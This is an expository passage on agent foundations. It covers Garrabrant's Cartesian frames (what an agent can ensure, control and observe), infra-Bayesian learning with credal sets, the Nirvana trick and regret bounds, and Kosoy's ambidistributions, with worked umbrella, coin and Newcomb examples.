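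Four worlds form 16 sets, counting the empty set and W. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, works out which of them stand in each relation to the umbrella agent:

| | Agent does not see the weather | Agent sees the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Can ensure | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} and all larger sets that contain one of them (7 in total) | the same 7, plus {ur, ns} and {nr, us} |
| Can control | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} |
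| Can observe | the empty set, W | the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, W |

Without sight, the agent controls only whether it carries the umbrella. It can't observe rain, {ur, nr}, because it has no row for "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none". With sight, it has that row, so it also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather. Garrabrant treats none of the four rows as more basic than the others. We could equally describe the agent as choosing whether to match or mismatch the weather, which would make "always umbrella" the complicated policy.

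If the agent can ensure a property, the environment can't prevent it. Ensuring it takes a row entirely inside S and preventing it takes a column entirely outside S, but every row shares a cell with every column. Sometimes neither side can force the outcome. An agent that can't see the weather can't ensure that the umbrella matches it, and no weather rules out a match. The blind game on "a equals d" has the same gap, which von Neumann's theorem closes when both sides can randomise.

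### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

In any frame with at least one column, no set is both controllable and observable. To prove this, suppose the agent could both control and observe a set S.

1. Because it controls S, it has an option a₁ that ensures S and an option a₀ that prevents S.
2. Because it observes S, it has an option a that means "if S, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁".
3. Take any column e. If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S.
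4. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are impossible, so no such option exists.

The same argument works within a single column. If any column contains one world inside S and another outside it, the agent can't observe S. So an agent can observe a property only if the environment alone determines whether it holds. This condition is not sufficient, as the agent without sight shows.

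Among frames over the four umbrella worlds, a bystander with one row and four columns can observe every set and control none. An agent with four rows and one column controls all 14 sets other than the empty set and W, and observes only those two. This is surprising, but Garrabrant explains that "observe" here means "make one's choice depend on". The bystander has only one option, so every "if S, do this, otherwise do that" reduces to taking that option. For the same reason, an agent can lose observables by gaining an option. An agent that must always carry an umbrella observes the rain in this sense, but no longer does once it may also leave the umbrella at home.

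### The meteor

To model a meteor that may strike before the agent is born, Garrabrant adds a third column to the frame of the agent that sees the weather, with the same world m in all four rows. The agent then controls nothing. Because every row contains m, it can't prevent any set of worlds that contains m or ensure any set that leaves m out.

The agent can still ensure some properties, such as {ur, us, m}, meaning it carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. It can also "observe" the meteor, although it never exists in the world where the meteor strikes. Every row has the same entry in the meteor column, so any conditional policy works there automatically.

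Garrabrant's first reply is to treat what an agent can ensure, rather than what it can control, as its output. His second is an operation he calls "assuming", which deletes columns from the frame. Assuming that no meteor strikes restores the two-column table, and the agent regains its four controllable sets.

The assuming operation, which deletes columns, works equally well whether a meteor has a one-in-a-billion chance or is almost certain. The frame doesn't indicate which columns an agent can safely delete. If the meteor had a known probability of 0.001, we could keep every column and give the payoff "the agent carries an umbrella" a guaranteed value of 0.999.

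### How control changes with the description

To compare agents, Garrabrant uses maps between frames called morphisms. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

The function g translates the first agent's options into the second agent's options, while h translates the second environment's options into the first's. The equation requires the resulting world to be the same whether the agent's option or the environment's option is translated. For example, one morphism from the umbrella agent without sight to the one with sight sends "umbrella" to "always umbrella" and "no umbrella" to "never umbrella", and leaves the weather unchanged.

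Garrabrant (2020) proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that the second agent can ensure and control everything that the first can. Every entry g(a) ⋆ f in row g(a) equals the entry a · h(f) in row a, so if row a lies inside S, row g(a) does too. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the agent with sight controls {ur, ns} and the agent without sight does not.

Two frames are "biextensionally equivalent" if deleting their duplicate rows and columns leaves the same table, apart from the names of the rows and columns. Equivalent frames have the same controllable and observable sets. The theory therefore satisfies Milnor's condition that duplicating one of nature's columns should not matter.

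Duplicate columns often appear when we describe the world in less detail. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of an agent that may ask for chocolate. Four columns record whether the available fruit is an apple or an orange, and whether chocolate is also available. If we record only the agent's enjoyment, and it enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, each apple column becomes identical to the matching orange column, so two columns are enough.

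Such a change of detail does not affect control of a property that both descriptions can express, but it can affect observation. In Garrabrant's example, someone asks an AI whether a number is prime. The AI can give a fixed answer and stay cool, or work out the correct answer and become hot. It can observe whether the number is prime if the description leaves out temperature, but not if the description includes it, because then no option gives the right answer in both cases and keeps the AI as cool as a fixed answer would.

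Moving the boundary between agent and environment changes what the agent controls. Suppose two teammates set one bit each, a and d. As one agent, the team has four rows and one column, so it controls 14 of the 16 sets of worlds, including "a equals d". If we move the teammate who sets d into the environment, the remaining agent has two rows and two columns and controls only the value of a, even though the bits work exactly as before. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation "externalising", and the remaining agent is a subagent of the team.

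An agent can also become a subagent of its earlier self by committing, which deletes rows. In another example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver chooses between a seaside road worth 1, 5 or 7 depending on the weather, a highway worth 5 and a country road worth 6. The driver can guarantee 6, but only 5 after ruling out the country road. They prove that every subagent in their sense results from a commitment followed by externalising.

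Garrabrant also uses externalising to represent time. In one example, Yosef sets the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe sees it and sets the second, and Yosef sees both and sets the third. In Yosef's frame the second digit is not observable, because his first move can't depend on it. If we treat his first digit as part of the environment, the second digit becomes observable, but he no longer controls the first. As more moves pass into the environment, the controllable sets can only shrink and the observable sets can only grow.

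### Kumar's counterexample

Two frames can be combined into a sum or a product. In the sum, the agent chooses which frame to play, and the environment must have a response for each. In the product, the environment chooses the frame, and the agent must have an option for each. For example, the frame of the umbrella agent with sight is the product of a frame in which it always rains and one in which it is always sunny. More generally, an agent can observe S exactly when its frame is equivalent to the product of a frame with all its worlds in S and a frame with all its worlds outside S.

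The agent of a product can ensure only what it could ensure in both frames, and the same is true of control. The agent of a sum can ensure whatever it could ensure in either frame, apart from a degenerate case with an empty frame. Garrabrant first claimed that this also held for control, and gave the proof as "trivial". Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample with only two worlds, x and y:

| | First column | Second column |
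|---|---|---|
| Frame C, row 1 | y | x |
| Frame C, row 2 | x | x |
| Frame D, row 1 | x | y |
| Frame D, row 2 | y | y |

The agent of C can ensure x but not y, and the agent of D can ensure y but not x, so neither controls anything. The agent of the sum can choose row 2 of C to get x or row 2 of D to get y, so it controls which world results. To control a property, an agent needs one row that ensures it and another that prevents it, and here the two rows come from different frames. Garrabrant withdrew the claim and explained that early versions of the theory had dealt only with what an agent can ensure.

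### Coins and opponents in the same columns

The main limit of Cartesian frames for representing all three kinds of variable is that their columns have no probabilities. Suppose the agent in the three-bit system sets a without seeing the other bits. The system's frame then has two rows, one for each value of a, and four columns, one for each combination of c and d. Each of the eight cells contains a different world.

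| Property | Can ensure | Can prevent | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| c is 1 | no | no | 1/2 |
| d is 1 | no | no | 0 |

Swapping the names of the bits c and d leaves the frame's structure unchanged, so the frame does not explain why their guaranteed values differ.

Repeating columns in proportion to their probabilities doesn't fix this. A coin that lands heads three times out of four could have three columns for heads and one for tails, but the three heads columns would be duplicates. Deleting the extras leaves the same frame as for a fair coin.

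The list of ensurable sets also omits information that the table contains, such as whether the opponent sees a before setting d. An opponent who does has four strategies, and so four columns instead of two. The extra columns add no new worlds to either row, so the agent can ensure exactly the same sets as in the blind game. But the guaranteed value of "a equals d", with randomising allowed, falls from 1/2 to 0.

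Another possible repair is to let each "world" in the table be a lottery, since W can be any set. The three-bit system then needs columns only for d, and each cell contains a fair lottery between c = 0 and c = 1. This separates the coin from the opponent, but much of the theory is lost. The property "c is 1" is no longer a set of worlds, so we can't ask whether the agent observes the coin.

Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over the environment's options as future work. This would let them describe an agent that maximises expected utility. A single measure over all four columns would give c its probability of 1/2, but it would also give d a probability.

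Stuart Armstrong's link between Cartesian frames and his own "generalised models" has the same effect. A generalised model has a set of features, a set of possible combinations of their values and a measure Q on those combinations. To turn a frame into such a model, Armstrong takes every triple of an agent's option a, an environment's option e and a world w, and requires that

Q(a, e, w) > 0 exactly when a · e = w.

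Given a and e, the resulting world is then certain. Armstrong shows that every frame comes from at least one generalised model, and that every morphism between frames comes from a morphism between such models. But many different measures fit the same frame. In his example, where an agent may go for a walk and there may be bears, he suggests a weight of 1/8 for each of the eight cells. If we also use equal weights for the three-bit system, c and d each equal 1 with probability 1/2, and even the agent's choice of a gets a probability of 1/2. Other weights that fit the same frame make d equal 1 with probability 9/10. Armstrong's construction therefore adds probabilities to a frame, but cannot leave an adversarial variable without them.

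### Later uses and criticisms

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to many agents by giving the table one dimension for each agent. It keeps Garrabrant's definition of control and adds "manageability". An agent can manage a property if it can ensure that property on the condition that the others behave in particular ways, with certainty θ. If we count the coin as another agent, the agent in the three-bit system can manage "a equals c" with certainty 1/2. Applying the idea to "a equals d" would again require a probability for d.

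The AI researcher Rohin Shah summarised the theory in his Alignment Newsletter as a way of thinking about agency, and warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. He noted that it cannot apply directly to deterministic physical laws, because it starts from the assumption that the agent is free to choose. Garrabrant named uncertainty about logic and mathematics as a major open problem. Defining a frame requires a set of possible worlds, but an agent that has not finished a calculation can't tell which results are possible.

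Garrabrant soon moved on to another framework, finite factored sets. *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, introduces it as a way to model how things depend on one another without taking belief or agency as basic.

Researchers who study agents that learn from rewards are still working on the boundary problem. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we find a different agent depending on where we draw the boundary. For instance, we can plausibly count a stick in a person's hand as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The paper leaves a precise mathematical construction of such reference frames to further research. A Cartesian frame is one candidate for representing the boundary, but the paper also discusses quantities such as an agent's optimal policy, which we can't compute from a Cartesian frame without adding rewards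 and, where chance matters, probabilities.

Exchanging the rows and columns of a Cartesian frame swaps the agent and the environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) finds the same symmetry in a probabilistic setting, where swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also treats the two sides in parallel, with one model that predicts observations from actions and another that predicts actions from observations. Both papers include probabilities, which Cartesian frames lack, but they assume a fixed interface of actions and observations, whereas Garrabrant wanted to derive that interface.

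## Infra-Bayesianism, 2020 to 2026

An agent needs a list of possible worlds to write down a Cartesian frame, and it can't complete the list if the world is more complicated than the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel encountered a similar problem in learning theory and proposed a solution in a series of posts that began with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020). Diffractor is Appel's online name. Kosoy and Appel now recommend that newcomers start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

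### A learner smaller than its world

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete model of the world, and gives each one a probability. As observations arrive, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made them likely. Proofs that such a learner will do well usually assume realizability, which means the true environment is on the list.

A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so each one must be simpler to compute than the learner. But the real environment contains the learner, and perhaps other agents that are even more complex. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Kosoy described the agent as too big to fit into its own hypothesis space.

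A learner whose hypotheses don't include the true one may still do reasonably well, or it may fail badly. Gelb gives examples of both in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. In both, the learner assumes that it is watching tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If heads and tails in fact alternate, this probability settles at 1/2, which is the best approximation the learner has. If instead one head is followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the learner's predictions never improve. At the end of every long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to another toss with the same result, but the next toss has the opposite result.

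A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function computes the size of either the largest fully connected group in a network or the largest group with no connections. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a learner can find out which function it faces by asking for the value on a fully connected network of n points, where the answers are n and 1 respectively. The reply posted there was that the example is valid but such cases are contrived. It is very unlikely that anyone could specify a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

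### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Suppose every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the learner to model. A complete world-model must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, and any that the learner can compute may be wrong. Kosoy and Appel instead let a hypothesis be a credal set. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions over sequences that make those bits 0 with certainty. This set contains the true distribution, even though the learner can't describe that distribution.

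A credal set K used in this way is a crisp infradistribution. The lower expectation E_K(f) of a payoff function f is the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in K, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. Kosoy and Appel imagine that an adversary called "Murphy" chooses the worst distribution. If the learner guesses ten bits of the sequence and gets 1 for each correct guess, it can guarantee a total of 5, because it knows the even bits and Murphy can make every guess about an odd bit wrong.

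When the agent also acts, a hypothesis can be a set of environments. An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history of actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected payoff across the environments in the set is highest.

Kosoy and Appel use deterministic policies, so an agent that wants to randomise must use a device in its environment, such as the coin c in the three-bit system. The hypothesis must then specify whether Murphy can tamper with the device or make other variables depend on it. As in the blind game, if the agent copies c into a, then a is guaranteed to match d half the time only if d can't depend on c. Diffractor and Vanessa argue that an agent should not assume it has a private source of randomness, since a tiny robot, for instance, may have room only for an insecure one.

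Gelb uses a bet against Omega, an excellent predictor, to show what an agent gains from such hypotheses. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The agent can refuse to bet, or can answer and win $1.10 if correct or lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, expects to be right half the time and gain 5 cents on average, so he bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average result is 1.10/4 − 3/4, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega's choice could depend on the answers. Her worst case from betting is a loss, so she refuses.

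### Mixing hypotheses and merging them

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold several hypotheses and combine them in two ways. Suppose the probability that d is 1 lies between 0.8 and 1 under hypothesis A, and can take any value under hypothesis B. A bet that pays 1 if d is 1 has a lower expectation of 0.8 under A and 0 under B.

In a weighted mixture, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and Murphy chooses separately within each one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the bet is worth

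0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.72.

In a union, the agent gives the hypotheses no weights, so Murphy also chooses between them and the bet is worth min(0.8, 0) = 0. Given a choice between the bet and a sure 0.5, the agent with the mixture prefers the bet and the agent with the union prefers the sure payment. Adding a hypothesis to a union can lower the value of a bet but never raise it, and a single hypothesis of total ignorance makes the others irrelevant.

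### Updating without reversing a plan

A Bayesian conditions on new evidence by deleting the outcomes it rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Doing this to every distribution in a credal set can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through.

Suppose the agent sees the fair coin c and then sets a. Murphy knows the agent's policy and fixes d before the toss. The payoffs are:

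| | Heads, a = 1 | Heads, a = 0 | Tails, a = 1 | Tails, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d = 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After tails, setting a to 0 is never worse than setting it to 1, so the agent plans to do that. It then compares two plans for heads:

- Setting a to 1 after heads gives an average of 1 if d is 0 and 0.3 if d is 1, so the worst case is 0.3.
- Setting a to 0 after heads gives an average of 0.5 if d is 0 and 0.75 if d is 1, so the worst case is 0.5.

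The better plan is to set a to 0 after heads. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent conditions both distributions on this. Setting a to 1 is now worth 1 or 0.1, and setting a to 0 is worth 0 or 1, so the worst cases are 0.1 and 0 respectively. The agent switches to a = 1, even though its plan already accounted for heads. The example adapts one by Diffractor and Vanessa, in which the 0.1 is 0, so conditioning leaves the agent indifferent.

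The reversal happens because conditioning discards the payoffs after tails, which average 1 when d is 0 and 0.5 when d is 1. Those payoffs made d = 0 less harmful to the original plan than it seems after heads.

Kosoy and Appel fix this by replacing each distribution with an affine measure, a pair (m, b), where m is a list of probabilities that need not add up to 1 and b is the expected payoff from branches that the evidence has ruled out. The value of a payoff function f is the sum of m(ω) · f(ω) over the remaining outcomes, plus b. After heads, m adds up to 1/2 whether d is 0 or 1, while b is 0.5 if d is 0 and 0.25 if d is 1. Setting a to 1 is then worth 1 if d is 0 and 0.3 if d is 1, and setting a to 0 is worth 0.5 if d is 0 and 0.75 if d is 1, the same values as in the original plan.

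To return to a standard scale, let g be the payoffs on the branches that did not happen, and let V(x) be the lower expectation, before the evidence, of getting x on the observed branch and g elsewhere. The updated value of f is

[V(f) − V(0)] / [V(1) − V(0)].

In the example, V(0) is 0.25 and V(1) is 0.75, so a = 1 has an updated value of 0.1 and a = 0 has an updated value of 0.5. With a single distribution, g cancels out and the formula gives the ordinary conditional expectation. A Bayesian can therefore ignore the branches that didn't happen, but an agent with a credal set can't, because the expected value of those branches may differ between distributions in the set.

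For a weighted mixture, the agent updates each hypothesis by this formula and multiplies its weight by V(1) − V(0), calculated under that hypothesis. This difference replaces the probability of the evidence in Bayes' rule and measures how much the worst case depends on what happens on the observed branch.

In general, infradistributions are sets of affine measures that meet some technical conditions. Kosoy and Appel proved that we can also describe them as functions that assign a value to each payoff function. Such a function must be monotone (raising a payoff never lowers the value), concave (an even mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the average of their values) and continuous. It must also give the constant payoffs 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1. An ordinary expected value meets these conditions and is also linear.

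### Laws

Different sets of environments can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the agent sets a to 0 or 1, and Murphy chooses between an environment where d is always 0 and one where d is always 1. Adding an environment where d equals a and one where d is the opposite of a doesn't change the possible results, which are d = 0 and d = 1 whatever the agent does.

Infra-Bayesians therefore usually represent a hypothesis as a law, which assigns each policy an infradistribution over complete histories. In the three-bit system, if the agent moves first and the coin lands last, the law assigns a = 0 and a = 1 the same two credal sets as in the two-selves formula. The agent's choice of policy replaces the optimistic self's choice of a set.

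### The Nirvana trick

A law can also describe an environment that responds to the agent's policy, not just its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega, a perfect predictor, put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

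A set of ordinary environments does not capture Newcomb's problem, because Murphy may choose an environment in which Omega's prediction is wrong. Suppose the set has one environment for each prediction, with the opaque box full in one and empty in the other. The agent's worst case is nothing if it takes only the opaque box and $1,000 if it takes both. A maximin agent therefore takes both, even though taking only the opaque box earns more when Omega predicts correctly.

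The Nirvana trick makes wrong predictions unattractive to Murphy:

1. Write an environment for each policy that Omega might predict, and fill the boxes accordingly.
2. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, send it to "Nirvana", a state with an infinite or very high payoff.
3. Let Murphy choose the environment after the agent has chosen its policy.

| Agent's policy | Omega predicts one box | Omega predicts both | Worst case |
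|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy now always picks the correct prediction, and the agent takes one box. Nirvana never occurs. It only removes the impossible combinations from consideration.

In counterfactual mugging, another problem of this kind, Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average, while refusing earns nothing. An agent that has seen heads and ignores the tails branch would refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its update rule still counts the $10,000 it would have received after tails.

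Gelb's sequence replaces Nirvana with a contradiction. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a wrong prediction stops the model, and that branch's probability disappears. The agent minimises a loss between 0 and 1, so the missing probability adds no loss, and Murphy avoids the branch just as it avoids Nirvana.

Neither version works if a wrong prediction prevents the agent from disproving it. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts the million in one of them only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Murphy can choose the prediction that the agent would take both. The box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and cannot act against the prediction. The best it can do is take both boxes for $1,000, although a policy of taking only that box when it is full would in fact earn the million.

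The problem disappears in repeated play if Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake. If this happens with probability 0.01 per round, the probability that Murphy can keep up a false prediction for 500 rounds without a contradiction is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Gelb states a general condition, called pseudocausality, for the translation to handle a problem correctly. Roughly, if a policy differs from an optimal one only in situations that never arise under that policy, it must also be optimal.

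### Ultradistributions

An ultradistribution is the optimistic counterpart of an infradistribution. In the simplest case, it is a credal set evaluated by its best member:

U_K(f) = max over p in K of E_p(f) = −E_K(−f).

If K contains every distribution of a bit, the infradistribution assigns 0 to both "the bit is 1" and "the bit is 0", as for the adversarial bit d. The ultradistribution assigns 1 to both, as for the controllable bit a. For a fair coin, the infradistribution and the ultradistribution each assign 1/2 to both statements. Neither kind can represent a and d together, because infradistributions are concave and ultradistributions are convex.

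The names can be confusing when outcomes are scored as losses, because the worst case is then the largest expected loss. Gelb's "supracontributions", which earlier posts called "ultracontributions", therefore take a maximum, although the agent is still pessimistic.

An optimistic agent could also handle Newcomb's problem if we replaced Nirvana with an infinitely bad state. It would assume that Omega had predicted its choice correctly, because a wrong prediction would lead to that state, and it would take one box. But an optimistic agent's values are best cases, so they guarantee nothing about variables the agent can't control, as with the bets on red and blue.

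### Is Murphy too pessimistic?

People don't usually expect the worst from everything they can't control. Suppose an agent can either work or say goodbye to its family, and a meteor may be about to strike. Without a meteor, work is worth 1 and goodbyes are worth 0.2. With a meteor, work is worth 0 and goodbyes are worth 0.1. If the agent puts both possibilities into one credal set, the worst case is 0 for work and 0.1 for goodbyes, so it says goodbye every day instead of working.

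Murphy can also be worse than disorder. A minefield left over from a war is more dangerous than an empty wasteland, and a student who scores below 20 per cent on a test with five options per question would do better by guessing. Random disturbances tend to help in such situations, but an agent that treats them as adversarial expects them to harm.

The usual reply to the meteor example is to use a weighted mixture. If the agent gives 95 per cent weight to an ordinary world and 5 per cent to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, work is worth 0.95 and goodbyes are worth 0.95 · 0.2 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.195. The agent works, though it might still phone its parents if the call barely interfered with its work. If the meteor makes every action worth the same, the second hypothesis adds the same constant to every option and does not affect the choice. For the same reason, the update rule removes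 a hypothesis once nothing on the observed branch can change its worst case.

If disturbances may be harmless or helpful, the agent can include a hypothesis that describes them and learn whether it holds. Suppose the agent can bet one unit at even odds that the next odd-numbered bit will be 1, up to 1,000 times. Under hypothesis A the odd bits are unconstrained, and under hypothesis B each is 1 with a probability of at least 0.6, whatever came before. Under A, an agent that always bets could lose 1,000, but one that stops once it is 20 behind can lose at most 20. Under B, the agent that uses this stopping rule has less than one chance in 3,000 of ever falling that far behind, so its guaranteed average gain is almost 200. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, this policy is worth about 90, compared with 0 for never betting.

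These replies work only if the agent already has suitable hypotheses. A sceptic can answer that any law detailed enough to guide action in the real world may be nearly as hard to write down as a complete world-model. The agent also has to survive its experiments, which is easier with a loss of 20 than with a step into the minefield.

### Learning guarantees

Theorems from 2024 onwards describe how quickly an agent can learn which hypothesis to rely on. They use regret, the amount by which the agent's total payoff falls short of some standard. In the simplest setting, a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly picks an action (an "arm") and sees an outcome. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of payoffs, and the standard is the expected payoff of the best arm.

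In the robust version, each hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) of outcome distributions to every action a. Nature may pick a different distribution from the set in each round and may respond to everything that has happened so far. The standard is the guaranteed value of the true hypothesis:

V(M) = max over a of min over p in M(a) of E_p(payoff).

After T rounds, the regret is T · V(M) minus the agent's expected total payoff in the worst environment consistent with M. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) illustrates the setting with a household robot. The robot chooses its own actions. Fixed probabilities describe objects well enough, but describing people's behaviour requires a set of distributions.

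Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* applies the idea to traffic lights. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of trips out of the residential area and the expected traffic on the third road are unknown constants. But the split between beach and cinema may change from day to day and even depend on the lights. Stochastic bandits don't apply because the split has no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms usually assume that the payoff varies in a regular way with the arm, but here a slightly longer red light could send everyone to the beach.

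Kosoy's algorithm has a regret of order √N after N rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/√N. This is about the best possible rate even for stochastic bandits. The regret grows only logarithmically if there is a positive gap, which in a stochastic bandit means the difference between the best arm and the next best.

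Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear structure. Their learner forecasts with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's odds whenever they conflict with that hypothesis. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With |H| hypotheses, the total forecasting error therefore stays below ln(2|H|/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the learner runs. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12.2.

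Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too high. Suppose the true hypothesis implies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is always 0.8 and the market keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecasts are consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent keeps getting less than it expects. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits from such overestimates.

For robust linear bandits, they keep the √T growth of regret and reduce its dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis space from Z² to Z. For tasks with several steps per episode, which the framework also covers, they improve the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T. They also determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than a power of T with an exponent below 1. Their upper and lower bounds differ, however. For one kind of class, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4)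 and the lower bound as √T.

These regret bounds also bear on the pessimism objection, because several hypotheses can be true of the same environment. If one true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.5 per round and another guarantees 0.8, an agent with low regret on both will average at least about 0.8. The bounds hold for each hypothesis in the class separately, so they don't depend on the weights in a mixture.

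In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies prediction without actions. The learner may predict several labels at once, and the prediction is correct if it includes the true label and the unknown true hypothesis allows every label in it. For example, if the true hypothesis says only that the even bits of a sequence are all 0, the learner may predict {0, 1} for an odd bit but must predict {0} for an even one, because the hypothesis rules out 1. Kosoy proves that for every class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows as √N, or grows as N, up to logarithmic factors.

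*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses a variant in which the learner predicts a single label and makes a mistake only if the true hypothesis doesn't allow that label. Any guess about an odd bit in the example sequence is therefore acceptable.

Most of these bounds are on rounds or mistakes, not computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve √T regret in tasks with several steps. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies computing time for robust bandits. It also relates them to "smoothed" online learning, in which limits on the adversary's distributions prevent it from concentrating on a few bad cases. The allowed distributions also form a credal set, but a smoothed learner knows this set from the start, whereas a robust bandit learner has to discover it.

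## Ambidistributions: one function for all three kinds of variable

Infradistributions can represent the coin and the adversarial bit, and ultradistributions can represent the coin and the controllable bit, but neither can represent all three. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a more general object, the ambidistribution, in a brief online note. An ambidistribution is a function Q that takes a payoff function and returns a number, which we can read as the agent's guaranteed value. Kosoy believes that all or most of the note's claims are true, but has not written out every proof in detail. When a system has finitely many outcomes, we can check many of the claims by hand.

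### Three conditions on a guaranteed value

Q is an ambidistribution if it meets three conditions for all payoff functions f and g:

- Monotone: if f pays no more than g in any outcome, Q(f) ≤ Q(g).
- Positively homogeneous: Q(λf) = λQ(f) for every number λ ≥ 0.
- Constant-additive: Q(f + k) = Q(f) + k for every constant k.

Every guaranteed value meets these conditions. If g is at least as large as f everywhere, the agent can use its strategy for f and secure at least as much under g. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 is like counting in cents instead of dollars, so it doesn't change which strategies are best. The multiplier can't be negative, because that would reverse the agent's goal. Neither side can affect a constant added to every payoff, so the guaranteed value changes by exactly that constant.

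The conditions also imply that an error in the payoffs changes the value by no more than the largest error in any payoff. If f and g never differ by more than 0.1, then f ≤ g + 0.1, so Q(f) ≤ Q(g) + 0.1. The same holds with f and g exchanged, so Q(f) and Q(g) differ by at most 0.1. For systems with infinitely many outcomes, Kosoy requires the outcomes to form a compact space and the payoff functions to be continuous.

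Kosoy also suggests a looser version that drops homogeneity, constant-additivity or both but keeps this limit on errors. Suppose a is 0 by default and setting it to 1 reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2, so that Q(f) is the larger of f(0) and f(1) − 0.2. The payoff "a is 1" is then worth 0.8, but doubling the payoff raises its value to 1.8 instead of 1.6. Xia calls functions niveloids if they are monotone and constant-additive but need not be homogeneous, so the version of the two-selves theorem with penalties applies to them.

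### The three-bit system in one function

Suppose the agent sets a and the opponent sets d, neither seeing the other's choice, and then the coin c falls. Let M(a, d) be the payoff averaged over the two results of the coin:

M(a, d) = ½ f(a, 0, d) + ½ f(a, 1, d).

If the agent sets a to 1 with probability p, its guaranteed value is

Q(f) = max over p of min over d of [ p · M(1, d) + (1 − p) · M(0, d) ].

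The table gives the values of some statements and their negations.

| Statement | Value of the statement | Value of its negation |
|---|---|---|
| a is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| d is 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a equals d | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a and c are both 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| c and d are both 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a and d are both 1 | 0 | 1 |
| all three bits are equal | 1/4 | 3/4 |

This function is neither concave nor convex. The value of a sum can be lower than the sum of the values, as with "a is 1" and "a is 0" (1 against 2), or higher, as with "d is 1" and "d is 0" (1 against 0). The same is true of programs that mix angelic and demonic choices. Kosoy writes the space of ambidistributions with a heart symbol because a heart is not a convex shape.

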